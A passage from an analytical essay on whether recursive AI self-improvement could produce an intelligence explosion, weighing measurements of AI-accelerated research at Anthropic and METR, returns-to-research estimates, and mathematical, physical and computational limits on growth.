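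Anthropic says of AI doing this without people, "We are not there yet." Its most impressive example is an April 2026 experiment on whether a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. The researchers measured the gap between the weak model's performance alone and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers, then tested how much of that gap a better method could close. Two human researchers closed about 23% of it in roughly a week. A team of Claude agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined working time and about $18,000 of computing.

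The agents designed every experiment themselves, so they did more than write code to specification. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models. An open problem with a fixed score is also easier to work on than most research, where part of the difficulty is deciding what counts as success.

According to Anthropic figures cited by GovAI, AI systems were completing 26% of the company's internal AI R&D work with only high-level supervision by August 2026, up from 1% five months earlier. ai-monitor's *#waskannschonpassieren* (2026), a German blog post about a letter from AISI to the British prime minister, reports that OpenAI's agents finish nearly half of their multi-hour research tasks without human help. AISI says that people still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue.

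Walsh's distinction now applies most strongly to that remaining human work. Anthropic tested it by finding 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken a detour, and so had room to improve, and asking models what they would have done next. A Claude model that could see how the session turned out judged the answers. It rated the suggestion from Opus 4.5, the best model of November 2025, above the human's choice 51% of the time, and the suggestion from Mythos Preview, from April 2026, above it 64% of the time. On 127 other moments, where the human's next move was already strong, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time.

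Anthropic responds that this kind of judgement may not matter very much. Breakthrough ideas arrive years apart, and in between researchers mostly scale something up, see what breaks and fix it, which Claude does well. This argument has some merit, but the work people still do limits the speed. If people must do a tenth of the work at their old pace, the whole process can be at most ten times faster, even if AI does the rest instantly. This is Amdahl's law, a rule from computing. Anthropic already has this problem, because people can't review code as fast as Claude writes it.

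The claim that each system is better at making the next improvement is closest to the proportionality thesis. Anthropic gives every new model the same task of speeding up code that trains a small AI model. Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. So as the models became more capable in general, they also became much better at one part of AI development, contrary to what Deep Speech 2 might suggest. The test can't show that general capability and this skill rose in proportion, and Anthropic warns that the size of the speed-up depends on how inefficient the starting code was.

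METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) looks at the whole company instead. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent eleven weeks examining internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. They compared how fast the models' scores on an index of benchmarks had risen since October 2025 with how fast they had risen over the previous year and a half. The new pace was 1.9 times the old one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. If so, AI added about 0.7 times the old pace, and everything else added about 0.2.

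The estimate is fragile. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and drops to 1.4 when the data include other companies' models. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning.

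If METR is right, earlier AI systems are now speeding up the development of later ones, with people still involved. That is one step in the cycle Good described, but a company could double its pace once and then stay at the new speed. Yampolskiy's kind of RSI would require the pace to keep rising with each new model used in the work. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks this may be close and says that a "naive extrapolation" puts full RSI less than a year away. METR observed no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but Anthropic's redactions include METR's analysis of the possible bottlenecks.

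## Would the gains from self-improvement run out?

Even if AI took over AI research completely, each improvement might be smaller than the one before, or harder to find. Walsh noted that people who expect a singularity usually assume each generation improves on the last by a constant fraction, but most AI systems so far had made quick gains and then struggled to improve further.

In Walsh's example, a machine keeps improving forever but stays below a fixed ceiling, because each gain is half the previous one. If the machine starts at 1 and first gains 1/2, its intelligence is 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + ..., which approaches 2 but never reaches it. The gains of the self-optimising program in Yampolskiy's 2015 paper run out even faster, and the program ends up less than 24% better than it started.

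Yampolskiy replied that shrinking gains can still add up without limit. His example was the harmonic series, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + ... The third and fourth terms together exceed 1/2, as do the next four, the next eight, and so on, so the total eventually passes any number. It passes Walsh's ceiling of 2 at the fourth term.

The mathematics is right, but so is Walsh's claim, which was only that the total "could be bounded". The harmonic series also grows very slowly. It takes 12,367 terms to pass 10, or about 1,030 years at one improvement a month, and it would take nearly 23 million years to pass 20. A machine whose total improvement is bounded could improve much faster. If each gain in Walsh's series were 99% of the last, instead of half, the total would never exceed 51, but it would pass 10 after 20 months.

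A total can grow without limit and still not explode. The sum of the first n terms of the harmonic series has no upper limit, but it grows only logarithmically, as about ln n + 0.58, where ln is the natural logarithm. In 2015 Yampolskiy had listed logarithmic returns among the possible obstacles to recursive self-improvement.

### How long does each round take?

Neither series accounts for how long each round of improvement takes. Toby Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* focuses on this generation time. Ord proves that intelligence becomes infinite at a finite date if and only if the gains add up to infinity and the generation times add up to a finite number. If the rounds stay too long, only a finite number of them fit before any given date, so the total gain by then is finite, however large each gain is.

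The table applies this to Yampolskiy's harmonic gains, with time in months.

| Length of the nth round | Growth over time | Passes 10 after | Passes 20 after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Logarithmic | 1,030 years | 22.7 million years |
| 1/n | Linear | 10 months | 20 months |
| About 1/(n ln n), after a first round of 1 month | Exponential | 4.0 months | 4.8 months |
| 1/2^n | Infinite at 1 month | Just under 1 month | Just under 1 month |

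In the second row, the gains and the times are the same series, so intelligence grows linearly with time. In the third, the time for n rounds grows like ln(ln n) and intelligence grows like ln n, so intelligence grows exponentially with time. In the last row, all the rounds together take 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + ... = 1 month.

The third row meets Walsh's own criterion for a singularity, so harmonic gains are compatible with one. But the 12,367th round would have to take about 23 seconds, and Yampolskiy doesn't mention the length of a round in his reply. The last row shows that a mathematical singularity can be physically meaningless, because after 165 rounds the machine has reached only about 5.7, and the next round would be shorter than the Planck time (about 5 × 10^−44 seconds), below which current physics has no reliable account of time.

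Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. Developing new chipmaking technology takes decades, and designing a better pretraining process takes months. An AI can rewrite the software around a model in seconds, but that changes only a small part of what makes the system good at research. Once generations stop getting shorter, harmonic gains produce logarithmic growth again. Exponential growth could continue only if each gain were proportional to the intelligence already reached.

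### Do better systems find better improvements?

Yampolskiy's second reply was that a self-improving system may also get better at finding improvements, so that later discoveries have more impact. He considered it "just as possible" that returns won't diminish, though he gave no evidence for equal odds. This reply is much stronger than his argument from the harmonic series, and researchers have since tried to measure whether it holds.

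The usual starting point is the equation dA/dt = kA^r, where A is the AI's capability, dA/dt is how fast it is rising, k is a constant, and r is how strongly present capability affects further progress. Growth is linear if r = 0, quadratic if r = 1/2, and exponential if r = 1. If r is greater than 1, growth is hyperbolic and capability reaches infinity at a finite date. With r = 2 and k = 1, a machine that starts at 1 follows 1/(1−t), Walsh's example of a real mathematical singularity. Harmonic gains at a constant pace correspond roughly to dA/dt = e^−A, so each extra unit of capability makes progress about 2.7 times slower.

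Better AI raises r by supplying more research labour, but the remaining ideas may be harder to find, which would lower it. Walsh made a version of the second point, borrowing the "complexity brake" from Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen. Allen's idea was that the deeper scientists go into a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need to go further. Walsh wrote that even exponentially improving AI might not keep up if the problems got harder faster. Yampolskiy didn't answer this point directly.

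Economists combine the two forces in one equation, dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β), where L is research labour, δ is a constant, λ measures how much extra researchers help, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If AI does all the research, L grows in proportion to A, and the exponent r becomes 1 + λ − β. Progress then accelerates when λ/β is greater than 1, the same threshold as for r. Researchers usually report this ratio, called the returns to research, which is roughly the number of times AI's efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles.

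Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimated the returns for several kinds of AI software. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* made its own estimate. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, compares these estimates with a new one and with an older one for chess by Erdil and colleagues.

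| Software | Estimate by | Central figure | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models | Ho and Whitfill | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Computer vision | Ho and Whitfill | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Computer vision | Forethought | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Mainly the computing needed to run AI | Tadepalli | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Chess | Erdil and colleagues | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |

Most of the central estimates favour Yampolskiy, but nearly all the ranges include values below 1. Tadepalli's estimate suggests the balance may be close. AI became about 2.5 times more efficient each year while research staff at the leading companies grew about 2.4 times, so doubling research effort slightly more than doubled efficiency. In Tadepalli's model, an explosion also requires AI to take over new research tasks quickly enough that the tasks left to people don't limit progress. Both conditions held in 49% of simulations, but Tadepalli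 warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion because the inputs are too uncertain.

The main uncertainty is how fast AI software improves. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) lists estimates of 3-fold, 3.5-fold and 10-fold improvement a year. In one analysis that Tadepalli uses, however, improvements that work equally well at any scale made training only about 2.6 times more efficient in total from 2012 to 2023. Most of the other gains grew with the amount of computing, so an AI confined to its existing hardware might find far fewer gains than the historical record suggests.

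In the September 2026 paper with Hinton and Bengio, Chan and colleagues calculated what would happen if Ho and Whitfill's estimates continued to hold after full automation. The first doubling of software quality would take 4.5 months, and each later doubling would take 76% as long as the one before, so the ninth would take about 15 days. The pace of progress would rise tenfold in about a year and a half.

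A training run can now take three months or more, so the schedule would need several doublings from each new model, or a way to keep improving a model without retraining it from scratch. The calculation also uses an average λ of 1.40, which means doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace. Economists usually assume the pace less than doubles, because researchers duplicate each other's work.

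Forethought's simulations, which hold computing power constant, suggest that AI progress averaged over a year could easily be more than 3 times faster and might be more than 10 times faster, but not 30 times faster without a major paradigm change. The Alignment Forum version of the study estimates a roughly 60% chance that software progress keeps accelerating after the initial jump.

Experiments could be a tighter constraint than ideas. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, show that the answer depends on whether extra thinking can replace extra computing. If it can't, a huge automated workforce waits for its experiments to run, and software alone produces an explosion only if human researchers could have produced one too. Cunningham and colleagues describe attempts to measure this substitution as inconclusive.

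They also estimate how much AI improvements speed up research now, while people still do part of the work. They calculate that for progress to accelerate without more people or computing, a one-point rise on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, must raise research productivity by at least 15%. They roughly estimate that the increase has been 9% since coding agents arrived, and that it is growing. This is compatible with returns above 1, because the estimates of returns describe what would happen once AI does all the research.

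Even if an acceleration is measured, it might not last. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts", in which AI rapidly improves one part of the process until that part has little room left to improve. Code that already uses half of a chip's capacity, for instance, can at most double in speed. The self-optimising program has the same problem, since it looks for only one kind of improvement. Ord adds that no measurement over a limited period can establish whether growth is heading for a mathematical singularity, because that depends on how returns behave at every higher level.

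### Does the answer depend on the scale?

Walsh's quibble that exponential growth becomes linear on a logarithmic scale also applies to diminishing returns. If we score the harmonic machine by e^A instead of A, its score after n rounds is about 1.78n, so its gains per round stay roughly constant instead of diminishing.

Ord shows that switching to a logarithmic scale does not change whether a quantity grows without limit, or the date at which it becomes infinite if it does so at a finite time. On a scale of doublings, 1/(1−t) scores 0, 1, 2 and 3 at t = 0, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875, and still becomes infinite at t = 1. Walsh's halving series stays bounded on either scale. His quibble is therefore a problem for his own exponential definition of the singularity, but not for a mathematical singularity.

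Some scales have a limit, however, which can change the result. A system whose average time between mistakes becomes infinite has only reached 100% accuracy. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) discusses using pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, to pace AI development. This loss can't fall below zero, so improvements on that scale must eventually shrink, whatever happens to the model's other abilities.

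### How far away are the physical limits?

Walsh's argument from limits starts with physics. No machine can send a signal faster than light or predict exactly when an atom will decay. He added that complex systems can have limits of their own, such as Dunbar's number, the limit of 100 to 250 stable relationships that brain size seems to place on people. Intelligence might have a similar limit, and Walsh saw little reason to assume that it lies far above human intelligence.

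Yampolskiy's best answer is that the limits may be too distant to matter in practice. AI could far surpass people before the gains from self-improvement run out. For a sense of scale, Ord notes that the Sun is one of about 200 billion stars in our galaxy, and today's AI runs on a small part of the energy available on one planet.

But even if physical limits are distant, growth could reach other limits sooner. Ord's candidates include the best possible silicon chip, the best possible neural network and a shortage of training data. Ord finds it plausible that growth would be exponential at first, speed up as AI shortens the rounds of improvement, continue at a faster exponential rate once the rounds can't get any shorter, and finally level off. Yampolskiy would then be right about the period of faster growth, although Walsh would be right about the eventual levelling off.

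Yampolskiy also suggested that physical constants may change, and said this has been "demonstrated" for some of them, but gave no example. Comparisons of atomic clocks have found no drift in the fine-structure constant, which sets the strength of electromagnetism, and they limit any present drift to a few parts in 10^18 a year. A change could also lower a physical limit instead of raising it. Even if the constants do change, Yampolskiy imagined intelligence improving more slowly than they do, which would be too slow for an intelligence explosion.

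Yampolskiy also argued that a traveller would never reach an edge of the universe, because distant regions recede from each other faster than light. That is true, but the same expansion puts most of the universe's matter permanently out of reach. Krauss and Starkman's *Universal limits on computation* (2004), which Yampolskiy cites, uses the accelerating expansion to derive a finite limit on how much information any civilisation can ever process. The speed of light also restricts growth within the reachable region. A civilisation spreading at constant speed can reach eight times the volume in twice the time, but exponential growth soon needs more than that.

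### Does computational complexity stop an explosion?

Some problems are undecidable, meaning no program can answer every case correctly. The standard example is determining whether an arbitrary program will stop or run for ever. Walsh pointed out that no increase in performance changes this. Yampolskiy agreed, but replied that a machine doesn't have to solve undecidable problems to be superintelligent, and that there are plenty of solvable problems at every level of difficulty. This is a good reply, since people can't solve the undecidable ones either.

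Problems that can be solved, but only very slowly, are a more serious difficulty. A program that has to try every combination of n yes-or-no choices has 2^n to try, so doubling the computer's power lets it handle just one more choice in the same time. Trying every order of n items is worse, because going from 20 items to 21 takes 21 times the power. Exponentially growing power can therefore bring only slow progress on such problems.

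Walsh allowed that AI often gets round this with heuristics, shortcuts that usually find a good answer without trying every possibility, but he expected some problems to resist even those. For an intelligence explosion, it matters more whether designing better AI is one of those problems than whether some problems are undecidable. In 2015 Yampolskiy thought that creating recursively self-improving software was probably NP-complete. NP problems have solutions that are easy to check, and the NP-complete ones are the hardest of them, so a fast method for any one would give a fast method for all. If he was right, and if NP-complete problems have no fast method, as most computer scientists expect, then there is no fast way to find the perfect design. That wouldn't prevent a machine from finding a better design than its present one, which is all that each round of self-improvement requires.

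Yampolskiy also credited Walsh with the view that quantum computing, or some future "hypercomputation", avoids most of these limits. Walsh had claimed only that machines confined to traditional models of computation would probably run into them. Quantum computers don't help with undecidable problems, because an ordinary computer with enough time and memory can simulate a quantum one and so decide anything it can.

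No one knows how a quantum computer could solve NP-complete problems efficiently either. Grover's algorithm, a quantum method for searching through possibilities, needs only about the square root of the usual number of steps. For 100 yes-or-no choices, that reduces about 10^30 steps to about 10^15, but the work still doubles with every two choices added.

A hypercomputer could compute things that no Turing machine can, but nobody has built one. In his 2015 paper, Yampolskiy reports an argument by the computer scientist Jiří Wiedermann that building one is impossible, because it would need information that cannot be computed.
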